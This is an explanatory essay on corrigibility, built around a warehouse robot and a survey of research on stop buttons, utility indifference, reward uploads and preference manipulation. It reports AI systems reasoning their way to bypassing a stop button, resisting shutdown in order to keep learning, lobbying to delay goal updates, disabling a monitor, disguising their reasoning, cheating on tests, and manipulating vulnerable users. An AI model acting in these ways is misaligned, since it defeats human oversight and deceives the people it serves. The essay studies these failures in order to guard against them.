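V_stop and V_continue are the values of stopping the agent and letting it continue under a given objective. The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 she chooses at random, and she errs less often as b increases.

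Suppose the robot is considering two objectives as it stacks boxes beside the door. Continuing is 2 points better than stopping if only speed matters, and 2 points worse if the manager also wants this spot clear. With b = 1, she would press stop 12% of the time under the first objective and 88% under the second. Each stop in this spot therefore makes the robot less confident that only speed matters. If it began with a 10% probability that she wants the spot clear, one press raises that to 45% and a second raises it to 86%.

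The robot still learns little about what is wrong from one press of the stop button. The press shows only that stopping seemed better than continuing the route, perhaps because of the door, the noise or the way the robot was stacking the boxes. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot can also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If the manager could have steered the robot or told it what to do but pressed stop instead, she may have thought that no small change of route would be enough. But if the steering controls were at the other end of the building, she may have pressed stop only because the button was closer.

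*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the bright packaging attracts their attention, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

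Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a robot learned from routes that a simulated person demonstrated across a grid containing lava. The errors often didn't affect the robot's performance, but in the worst cases they led it to believe the opposite of the truth. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, so it learned badly wrong preferences. These simulations used demonstrations, not stops, but a robot can misread a stop in the same way.

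### When the press had another reason

Suppose the side door is an ordinary one and the manager presses stop because a customer has just phoned about the box. The robot's model allows only one explanation for a stop, which is that she is weighing speed against a clear door. The robot therefore raises its probability that she wants the spot clear from 10% to 45%, and a second stop there for a phone call would raise it to 86%. The robot would then avoid a good place to put boxes.

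The designer can add the missing explanation to the model. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something unrelated to the spot will make the manager press stop, whichever objective is right. One press then raises the probability that the objective is wrong to only 21%. However, the robot also learns more slowly when the door really is a fire exit, needing three presses instead of two before it thinks the objective is more likely wrong than right. If the manager tells the robot about the phone call, it can leave the probability at 10% without this slower learning.

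A robot that misreads such presses may also have less reason to wait for the next one. In the general formula by Wängberg and colleagues, the manager can make mistakes about good plans without making any about bad ones. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its plans and treats every press prompted by a phone call as a mistake. If these presses stop more than about 9% of its good plans, it will calculate that bypassing the button is better.

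But the manager has made no mistake, because the call changed the value of continuing. U should therefore be the plan's value when she decides, including anything she has just learned. A robot with this model has more reason to wait for her decision, since she knows about the call and it does not. The same is true if she stops the robot to protect a visitor whose safety matters to her, but if a bystander stops it, that may not reflect her preferences at all.

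*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two kinds of information. In its version of the assistance game, the person sends the robot an instruction about shutting down and their preferences about the task, and neither should depend on the other. Pressing stop could then halt the robot without changing what it believes about the door. But if the manager pressed stop because the door was a fire exit, she would have to tell the robot so separately, because it would not learn this from being stopped.

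## Replacing an objective that feedback cannot repair

A robot can learn from being stopped that the manager wants the side door clear, but only if it already considers that objective possible. Suppose it considers only two objectives possible, speed alone and speed with low stacks, and gives each a 50% chance. The manager presses stop while it is building a tall stack in front of the fire exit. As before, she would press stop 12% of the time if the robot's action suited her and 88% of the time if it didn't. The robot's probability that she wants low stacks therefore rises to 88%.

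The next morning the robot builds a low stack in front of the fire exit, and she stops it again. Under either objective she has no reason to object to a low stack, so the chance that she presses the button is 12% under both, and the robot's probabilities for the two objectives don't change. The robot attributes the second stop to human error. If it also keeps an estimate of how reliable she is, that estimate will fall each time she objects.

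More feedback won't fix the robot's objective if every hypothesis on its list is wrong. Bayes' rule compares those hypotheses with one another, and their probabilities always add up to 1, so evidence against one raises the combined probability of the others.

### A sign error that defeats a shutdown order

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's mistake has this effect on a shutdown order. The original example is abstract, so it is adapted here to the warehouse. There is a 50% chance that the side door is a fire exit, and only the manager knows whether it is. Stacking boxes there gains 2 if it is an ordinary door and loses 50 if it is a fire exit, while stacking them elsewhere gains 1. The programmers should have written the value of using the side door as 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 for a fire exit and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that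 they typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

A robot with the plus sign values the side door at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it stacks boxes there whatever the manager tells it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the door is a fire exit, and these cases lower the average result by 2.5. Even if the result in every other case were the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

Carey then lets the manager order a shutdown, worth 0, once the robot is on its way. The faulty robot carries on because 2 and 54 are both more than 0. It assumes that the manager gives the best order more than 99% of the time and a random one otherwise. Shutting down is never best by the robot's figures, so it must conclude that her order was random. The robot's uncertainty about the door is the kind the off-switch game requires, but it doesn't extend to the fault, which is in how the robot values doors.

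The result improves if the programmers make the robot obey every shutdown order without weighing it up. The manager can then tell it to stack elsewhere, and shut it down if it heads for the side door anyway. A working robot gains 1 and a faulty one gains 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a detour would prevent her from giving the order, the faulty robot will take it. Carey tries two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so nobody gains anything. Compensating the robot for a shutdown, as in utility indifference, works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's payoff, but fails if it slightly increases it, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

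Milli and colleagues' check for missing features doesn't catch every such fault either. It tests whether the robot's model predicts the person's orders. Carey imagines software that records two different actions as the same one and always performs the worse of the two. This system would pass the check because it would seem to predict every order perfectly, and if the better action was shutting down, it would never shut down.

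Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify and that works even if they have made large errors elsewhere. The rest of the system should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and some incentive to keep it.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a broader objection to relying on uncertainty. An agent that defers to people because they know something it doesn't will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from them.

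Suppose an AI that runs the whole warehouse thinks the manager cares about fast deliveries, few breakages or low electricity use, with equal probability. It starts by maximising speed, sees her walking towards the off-switch, and concludes that speed was the wrong guess. Breakages and electricity now have a 50% chance each. Let the result be a score out of 100 on whichever of the two she really cares about (the numbers are invented):

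- If the AI compromises between the two, it scores 50.
- If it shuts down, she runs the warehouse herself. She is less efficient but knows what she wants, so she scores 60.
- If it avoids the shutdown, watches her until it knows which one she wants, and then pursues that, it scores 90.

With only the first two options, the AI would shut down willingly. The third gives it a reason to resist.

If she does want low electricity use or few breakages, she may be glad of the result. But if she was walking to the switch because of the fire exit, the AI will study her, settle on one of those two goals, and go on blocking the door. After that, it will learn nothing from her objections. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the beginning, so its early uncertainty doesn't protect her. Arbital adds that the AI may also resist if the programmers try to rewrite the rule by which it learns,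 because it will judge the change by where the present rule leads.

Making people's behaviour uninformative does not solve the problem, because the AI has a reason to defer to the manager only if her actions tend to reflect the right objective. If they do, the AI can also learn the objective by watching her.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short debate on this between Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley develops assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broad range of possible objectives would gradually learn what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. Even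 if the range left out the exact truth, he argues, an objective that secured 99.9% of the value would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. He adds that staying switched on to learn more is also a plan that might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the AI has a reason to seek approval for that too.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI can stop asking before it is certain, once it expects that more evidence won't be worth gathering. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to stop, but if the programmers had left a line out of the rule, the AI would not let them add it.

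Russell is right that the objection depends on a mistake by the designers. If the true objective is on the list and people's behaviour distinguishes it from the others, the AI will learn it. But people override a misspecified objective because designers make this kind of mistake, so a mechanism that works only when they haven't is of little use here. It may also be impossible to make the list broad enough. Carey argues that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and all possible values, so real systems will depend on approximations, any of which may leave out something that matters. The 99.9% also has to be a share of value, because an objective could agree with the manager about 999 boxes in 1,000 and still lose far more than 0.1% of what she cares about if the last box is in front of the fire exit.

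Gleave offers a more modest defence in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, arguing that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that an assistant that asks only when it is unsure is more useful than one that seeks approval for every small action. This seems right for everyday errors, but the defence requires the assistant's uncertainty to match how often it is wrong. The two don't match in Gleave's example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. It may hear you beg for chocolate and conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

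### Detecting a correction that fits no hypothesis

A robot could at least notice when none of its hypotheses explains a correction, and avoid learning the wrong thing from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for this and tests it on a robot arm. The arm carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for its height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

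The method relies on people not wasting effort. If she had wanted the cup lower, she would have pushed down. The robot therefore works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the push it felt:

β = k / [2 × (effort of her push − effort of the gentlest push)].

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of independent forces in it, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose her push had an effort of 10. If the gentlest equivalent push had an effort of 9, β is 3.5, and she probably meant to change height. If the gentlest had an effort of 1, β is about 0.4. Her push then took ten times the necessary effort, so she was probably correcting something other than height.

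The researchers used recorded pushes whose purpose they knew to turn β into a probability that a push concerns a feature the robot has. This probability controls how much the robot learns:

new weights = old weights − α × w × (change in the features).

The weights set how much each feature matters in the robot's objective, α is the normal learning rate, and w lies between 0 and 1. If the robot is sure that the push concerns a known feature, w is 1 and the robot learns as usual, but if it is sure that the push doesn't, w is 0 and the robot learns nothing.

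Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people pushing the arm as it carried a cup. People pushed once each time, to change the arm's height above the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated β as if the robot had known about only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the known features included the one the person was correcting. Pushes meant to correct an unknown feature still changed the known ones noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

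In the user study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, once with ordinary learning and once with the new method. In the two tasks where they were correcting a feature that the robot lacked, the new method kept the arm's path significantly closer to the one they wanted. In the other two tasks, the methods did not differ significantly, so the extra caution did not noticeably slow learning when the robot could understand the correction. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. Ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand, so other users might push less efficiently and their corrections might be harder to interpret.

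The method also relies on the size and direction of a person's push. A stop button provides neither, because every press takes the same effort. A robot that people can only stop would therefore need another test of fit.

Even when the method works, it leaves the robot's objective unchanged. The robot no longer concludes that the person wants the cup lower, but it hasn't learned that she wants it further away, so she will have to push the robot again next time. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but they warn that this is hard to do from a single correction because so many features might be missing. For now, a person has to find the missing feature. The robot can help by reporting that its model couldn't explain several corrections in the same place.

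### Uploading a new objective

Once somebody has found that the robot ignores fire exits, the manager has to be able to write a new objective into it directly, however improbable the robot would have considered that objective. Switching the robot off stops it from blocking more doors, but when it restarts with the same reward for boxes per hour, the same stack still scores best. If the restart also wipes its memory, the robot loses whatever it had learned from earlier corrections. Explaining the problem may not work either, if the robot treats the manager's explanation as evidence about the objectives already on its list.

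*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with two reward functions. The payload reward function specifies the current goal, and authorised people can upload a new one at an input terminal. The container reward function never changes, and it rewards the agent for scoring well on whichever payload reward function is currently in place.

On its own, this arrangement gives the agent a reason to interfere with the uploads. It could delay a payload that would be harder to score on, or manipulate people into uploading one that pays an enormous reward for nothing. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term at the moment of the change, which is a form of utility indifference:

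balancing term = expected future score under the old payload − expected future score under the new one.

The agent then expects the same total whether or not the upload happens.

Holtman tested this on a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth step, people upload a payload that takes away 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can build ten cars per step, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the upload. Without the balancing term, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was powerful enough, the upload never happened. With the term, it never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people uploaded the payload.

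In a second simulation, the agent lobbied again when its influence was moderate, but not when it was very weak or very strong. People who saw the factory still building petrol cars after the upload would assume a fault and destroy the petrol-car equipment. A working agent never provokes this attack, but it calculates its compensation by imagining a future in which it ignores the upload and the attack happens. Delaying the real upload delays the imagined attack and raises the compensation.

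Like other agents with utility indifference, this one plans as though the change will never come, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one run, it stopped production in the step before the upload to build extra petrol-car machinery, which it never used. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an earlier version of the design, in which the agent would not give up one petrol car to save the equipment for making electric ones. When that equipment failed, the agent had the right objective but no means of pursuing it. A heavy penalty for being unable to meet the later goal solved this, but the designers had written that goal in advance, and it is harder to protect the equipment for a goal that nobody has thought of yet.

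Outsiders may also try to tamper with the arrangement. In one of Holtman's simulations, a stranger offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term, and the agent accepts an offer of six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, it turns down 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. But a large penalty may also lead the agent to spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or to pay anyone who threatens to alter its reward function, even if the threat is hardly credible.

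*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) later generalised the approach. The agent works out which action would be best in a deliberately altered model of the world, then takes that action in the real world.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route and changes how the agent scores its actions, so that it has nothing to gain by avoiding an update. An update here means a new goal or a shutdown, sent through a channel that the designers have approved. The transformation has four steps:

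1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse updates, and refusing takes no effort. It then has no reason to do anything laborious to prevent them, such as disabling a button.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused all updates. That prediction becomes the reward for the action, even if the agent accepts them.
3. Accepting updates earns a small bonus.
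4. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and later rewards count for nothing. It still plans ahead, because the prediction covers the long-term results, but it gains nothing by preserving its goal.

The warehouse robot expects to shelve 40 boxes if it keeps working, 20 if it accepts a possible stop, and 35 if it first spends time disabling the button. With a bonus of 1, its scores change as follows.

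| What the robot does | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Works and refuses stops | 40 | 40 |
| Works and accepts stops | 20 | 41 |
| Disables the button and refuses stops | 35 | 35 |
| Disables the button and accepts stops | 35 | 36 |

The agent's best choice is now to do its work and accept a stop if one comes. Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until somebody sends an update, and that no other goal that accepts updates does better. The second result assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Designers must also ensure that disrupting the channel always takes some effort, since the agent has no reason to avoid a disruption that takes none.

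Hudson tested the idea on small grids and on language models. In one grid, an agent could meet two kinds of shutdown signal and was supposed to disable only the unapproved kind. It usually did this when trained with the transformation, but almost never with the other training methods. The language models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

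However, the models still cheated 92% of the time. The transformation makes an agent willing to have a bad objective replaced, but doesn't improve the objective itself. Hudson notes that an agent may do a lot of damage before anyone requests an update, and that people could also use the channel to replace a good goal with a selfish one. Another risk is that the design gives the agent a working way to refuse, which it may use if training doesn't instil the new scores properly. Carey's small verified module would be a sensible addition, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

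Neither Holtman nor Hudson can tell the manager which new objective to upload. If she adds a penalty for blocking this door, the robot may block the next one, so she should test the new objective on other doors before the robot goes back to work. Holtman's simulated agent plans perfectly for any objective it receives, but a robot whose policy came from months of training on boxes per hour will keep behaving as before until its engineers retrain it.

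## Carrying out a change of mind

When a customer's phone call makes the manager want a box at the dispatch dock instead of aisle four, the robot has to accept the new destination, plan a route from where it is now, keep any work that is still useful and undo anything she no longer wants. Her change of mind doesn't mean that the robot made an error or had a faulty objective.

The AI should not treat the stop as evidence that its trip to aisle four was a mistake, because aisle four was the right place to go until the phone call changed what the person wanted. It can record when each wish applied and judge each action by the wish in force at the time.

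The robot also needs to know how much a new wish covers. The phone call is about one box, so the robot should deliver that box and then go back to shelving. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this pattern in navigation, where an agent carries out an inserted task and then resumes the unfinished one from wherever it has ended up. If the manager wants all of today's boxes at the dock, the robot has no shelving to resume. When her instruction doesn't make clear which she wants, the robot should ask.

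### Why a model with fixed preferences fails

Many learning methods assume that a person's preferences never change, so an observation from last month counts as much as one from today. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the manager prefers aisle four (A) or the dock (B). It sees her make ten choices, each twice as likely if she prefers A. The odds double each time, reaching 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1 for A. Now she tells it to use the dock, an instruction that is 50 times as likely if she prefers B. The odds fall to 1,024/50, which is still about 20 to 1 for A, so the robot concludes that she probably misspoke, even though it heard her correctly.

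The problem grows as the robot observes more. After ten observations, she would have to give the instruction twice before the robot rated B more likely. After a hundred, she would have to give it 18 times, even if the robot counted each repetition as fresh evidence.

A robot that allows for change does much better. Suppose it is certain that she wanted A before, but thinks there is a 5% chance that she has since switched to B, so the odds before she speaks are 95 to 5 for A. Her instruction multiplies the second number by 50, which gives 250 to 95, or about 2.6 to 1, for B. More observations of her earlier choices would not change these odds, because they show only what she wanted then.

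The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of change. At 1%, the robot would still favour A by about 2 to 1, and at about 2% the two destinations are equally likely. The 5% is invented and unrelated to Anthropic's 5% of interruptions. Even at 2.6 to 1 against A, A has a more than one in four chance, so the robot should confirm the destination if a wrong delivery would be expensive. A clear order from the manager may also deserve far more weight than 50 to 1.

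Another remedy is to discard old evidence. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a paper on training language models when preferences drift, includes a method that uses only data from a recent window. If the robot counted only the manager's last three choices, the odds would start at 8 to 1 for A, and her instruction would shift them to about 6 to 1 for B. But the robot would also discard wishes that still hold, such as keeping fragile boxes on low shelves, if she had no recent reason to repeat them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead models how preferences change, with a "preference mode" that can shift in response to what other people or machines do. A robot with such a model might learn that the manager often wants a box moved to the dock after a customer calls.

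People can also change their behaviour without changing what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them. The manager may always have wanted the quickest delivery and only now discovered that the dock is quicker. The robot should take the box to the dock either way, but if she was still learning, her early choices were poor evidence of her goal.

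### Reusing unfinished work

Once the robot accepts the new wish, it could restart the task, but that wastes work. Agents already repeat themselves often. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) reports redundancy rates above 80% in retail tasks where the customer's goal changed partway through a conversation.

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes deciding for each finished step whether to keep, repair or discard it. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user adds "also check the reviews", all three results remain valid. If the user no longer cares about the rating, the agent drops that filter and ranks the longer list. If the user wants to be near the airport instead, the agent can keep only the original search, because the rating filter was applied to hotels in the old location.

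An agent can easily miss the last point if it examines each step separately. The user's rating requirement hasn't changed, so the rating filter looks sound. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement can always avoid outdated results with the least work. The agent therefore has to record which requirements and earlier results each step used. When the user changes something, a language model identifies what changed, and an ordinary program follows the records to find every result that depends on it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) uses a similar test: a result stays valid if nothing read to produce it has changed since.

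In 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, this approach always gave a correct answer and cost 43% less than restarting. Reusing everything gave a correct answer in only 67% of cases. GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible saving when it judged each step separately and 90% when it only had to identify the kind of change from a paraphrased message. Chowdhury generated these messages instead of collecting them from users. The method can also miss outdated results if the records are incomplete.

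### Undoing what is no longer wanted

Some of an agent's finished steps have already had effects in the world. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how far the agent can undo them.

| Kind of action | Example | What the agent can do after a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete it |
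| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Cancel it and pay a fee |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Report that the new wish cannot be fully met |

They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". An agent cannot unsend an email, however well it plans after the change, but a designer can make it leave irreversible steps until last. For example, the warehouse robot can bring a box to the loading bay early and wait for confirmation before handing it to the driver.

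Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far to go back. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can from that point on, and plans again. They tested this on simulated event planning, travel booking and report writing. Another model rated the results 3.07 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and restarting, and above the 2.78 for carrying on without undoing anything. The agent discarded 0.78 finished actions per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart.

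The saving may be smaller in practice. An average below one suggests that the conflicting action was usually the agent's most recent, so there was little else to undo. If the conflict lay ten steps back, the rule would also undo later work that the change didn't affect, whereas Chowdhury's records would let the agent keep it.

Undoing an action should not erase what the agent learned from it. *Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as operating-system processes, calls for "rollback without amnesia". If the robot found a blocked passage on its way to aisle four, it should remember this after it turns back.

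The robot should also check whether the manager wants anything undone. If it has already put twelve boxes in aisle four, her new wish may apply only to the thirteenth, and fetching the first twelve would be work nobody asked for.

### How well web agents adapt

Zou and colleagues built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on shopping, map, forum, coding and content-management websites. For each task, a language model wrote an altered version of the original request and a later message that restores the original. The message adds a missing requirement, revises a wrong one or retracts an unnecessary one. The researchers tested six models, sending the message 60% of the way through the agent's run on the altered request.

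When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about 55% of tasks and the others in 23% to 44%. The researchers also ran each task without sending the message, but still judged the result against the final request. The paper's counts give these success rates for Opus:

| What the message does | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
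| Adds a requirement | 13% | 55% |
| Revises a requirement | 2% | 54% |
| Retracts a requirement | 30% | 52% |

The runs without the message show how often an agent can succeed without adapting at all. After a revision this almost never happens, because the agent is pursuing the wrong thing. After a retraction it is fairly common, since a result that meets an unnecessary requirement may also meet the looser request. The 54% for revisions is therefore better evidence of adaptation than the 52% for retractions. (Two captions in the paper's appendix reverse the labels on these counts, but only the reading used here agrees with its graphs.)

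In one failed run, the user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to a university, then gave a different starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and gave times for the wrong journey. When a message like this comes late, the agent has more earlier work to correct. Even so, Opus did better when the message came 80% of the way through than at 20% (57% against 47%), while DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse (24% against 30%).

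InterruptBench covers only part of a change of mind. The final request is what the user meant all along, and the messages do not invalidate the agent's progress, so the test provides little evidence about how well agents undo their work. The six models tested are also no longer the newest.

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models on 181 web tasks, including some in which the user replaces an earlier preference with a new one. Agents met every requirement in 28% of tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol, 37% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the five. The tasks differ from InterruptBench's, so these figures do not show whether models have improved. Changing requests also do not account for all the failures. In 30 tasks where the user only added requirements, agents did better in 32% of cases than when they had every requirement at the start, and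 worse in 28%.

Agents have more trouble when users replace or withdraw earlier wishes than when they only add new ones, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found with eight models in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Given the final request directly, the models earned full credit in 58% to 64% of tasks. When they had to work it out from a dialogue full of replaced and withdrawn wishes, this fell to between 18% and 26%. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the dialogue did. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a direct request, 0.73 after a dialogue with no changes and 0.47 after one of the same length with changes. The hardest dialogues probably contain more reversals than most users would produce, but even in the easiest setting the models earned full credit in only 29% to 45% of tasks.

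It seems to help if the agent keeps its progress but restates the request. In *DynaRev*, combining all the instructions into one current request raised the average share of requirements that DeepSeek's model met from 65% to 72% and reduced the number of steps the model needed. Resetting the browser lowered the share to 59%. In a test by Chowdhury with GPT-5, agents that kept their progress and the full message history passed 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. When a summary of the finished and remaining work replaced the history, they passed 52% of the time.

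An up-to-date list of requirements solves only part of the problem. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a separate model maintain such a list, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfect list raised it to 0.55, still below the 0.78 for a direct request.

### Changing the wish instead of serving it

An agent may find it easier to change what a person wants than to provide it. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering a box where the manager wants it, but loses 3 if she changes the destination late from aisle four to the dock. If it tells her the dock is full, which uses 1 point's worth of time, she will stay with aisle four and the robot will earn 9 points instead of 7, whether or not the dock is full. So the robot has a reason to influence her instructions, even though it obeys all of them.

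Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model replaces the standard single reward function with a family of functions, written R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. Each action can change θ as well as the world, so a designer must decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state he rates seeing them at −100, but once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at the time, showing him the material three times totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Leaving him alone scores less, so the system converts him.

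The obvious choices of θ all have drawbacks:

| Wish that scores each step | Response to a change of mind | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The first one | Ignores it | The agent may hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The one at that moment | Accepts it | The agent gains by steering people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| The last one | Accepts it | Earlier objections to the agent's influence count for nothing |

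The middle row is the rule suggested above to keep the phone call from counting against the trip to aisle four. It works well for judging past actions, but using it as a training goal rewards a robot for manipulating the manager. Holtman's balancing term would remove the gain from delaying a new instruction, though a robot trained to win approval could still learn to shape the manager's wishes in other ways.

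Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious rule allows only behaviour that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule would stop the system from doing anything. Looking only one step ahead does not remove the problem either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

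In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. A designer who checks a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

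Later work pays more attention to the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that any system that structures people's choices also shapes their preferences, so designers should govern how preferences develop. They want changes that people endorse on reflection and that do not result from manipulation. This would allow the good effects of a tutor or therapist, which a ban on influence would rule out. But it requires telling good influence from bad, and researchers disagree about how to do that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to whole populations, whose values also drift.

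A narrower rule is enough for a warehouse. The robot may tell the manager that the dock is full if that is true and relevant to her decision, but it should get no reward for persuading her to keep the old plan.

### When an earlier self asked for a commitment

Sometimes a person asks an AI in advance to refuse a later request. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

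One argument for following her present instruction is that she is the one who now has to live with the decision. She may also have learned something new, such as a better test result from her doctor. And an assistant that may refuse her because of an old instruction has to judge which of her wishes is the real one, which is a dangerous power to give a machine that people may need to correct.

Holding people to an earlier wish can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop. Studies reviewed by Kanwal and Tran show that people already tend to persist with failing plans because of what they have invested in them. A machine that enforced those plans would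 make this worse.

But Alice foresaw this request and asked the assistant to refuse it. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, she cannot bind herself. Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but switch to the immediate one as the moment approaches, without having learned anything new. Hunger and other passing states have similar effects.

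Alice's foresight also affects what the assistant can infer. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that her considered view has changed. She would ask for fast food in 90% of weeks if it had, and in 60% of weeks if it hadn't. Her request then raises the probability only to about 7%, whereas the manager's call for the dock raised the probability of a change of mind from 5% to about 72%. The manager would rarely have asked for the dock without a change of mind, but Alice expected to ask for fast food even if her considered view stayed the same. If she also mentions the test result, the assistant has better evidence of a real change.

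This calculation does not settle whose wish should count, since one could argue that Alice is entitled to fast food even if she will regret it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour can resolve such cases, but they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

A sensible default is to follow the present instruction unless the person has clearly asked for a commitment that covers it. Even then, the assistant could delay acting on the instruction instead of refusing permanently. If Alice agreed in advance that she could cancel the rule with a day's notice, a craving would usually pass within the day, but a real change of mind would last longer. If the assistant declines to help, it should not stop her from phoning the restaurant herself.

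A commitment should never disable the halt. Alice can reasonably ask the assistant not to order certain food, but if it misreads the rule and starts cancelling her other groceries, she must be able to stop it immediately.

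## Stopping an agent to protect other people

A protective override serves someone other than the principal, who may oppose it. Overrides that correct an error, replace a faulty objective or carry out a change of mind all serve the principal. But suppose a visitor steps in front of a warehouse robot and a bystander presses stop. The robot had the right box and was on the right route, so the warehouse manager loses some time and gains nothing. If the manager would rather keep a fire exit blocked than lose an hour of deliveries, the people who rely on the exit need a control that she can't veto.

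### What a bystander's press is worth to the robot

Suppose the robot's plan is worth 2.8 to the manager on average, as in the off-switch game, and a bystander will press stop in a quarter of cases. These presses have nothing to do with the plan's value to her, because visitors walk into the aisle on good trips and bad ones alike. If the robot counts only the manager's interests and lets the bystander stop it, it expects

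0.75 × 2.8 = 2.1.

The robot prefers to block the button because doing so has an expected value of 2.8. It treats the bystander the same as the faulty circuit that cuts its power at random.

Now suppose that in each of those cases the robot would also do somebody a harm of 10, and that it counts this harm. Blocking the button is then worth only

2.8 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.3.

Allowing the press is still worth 2.1, because the stop prevents the harm. The robot now leaves the button alone.

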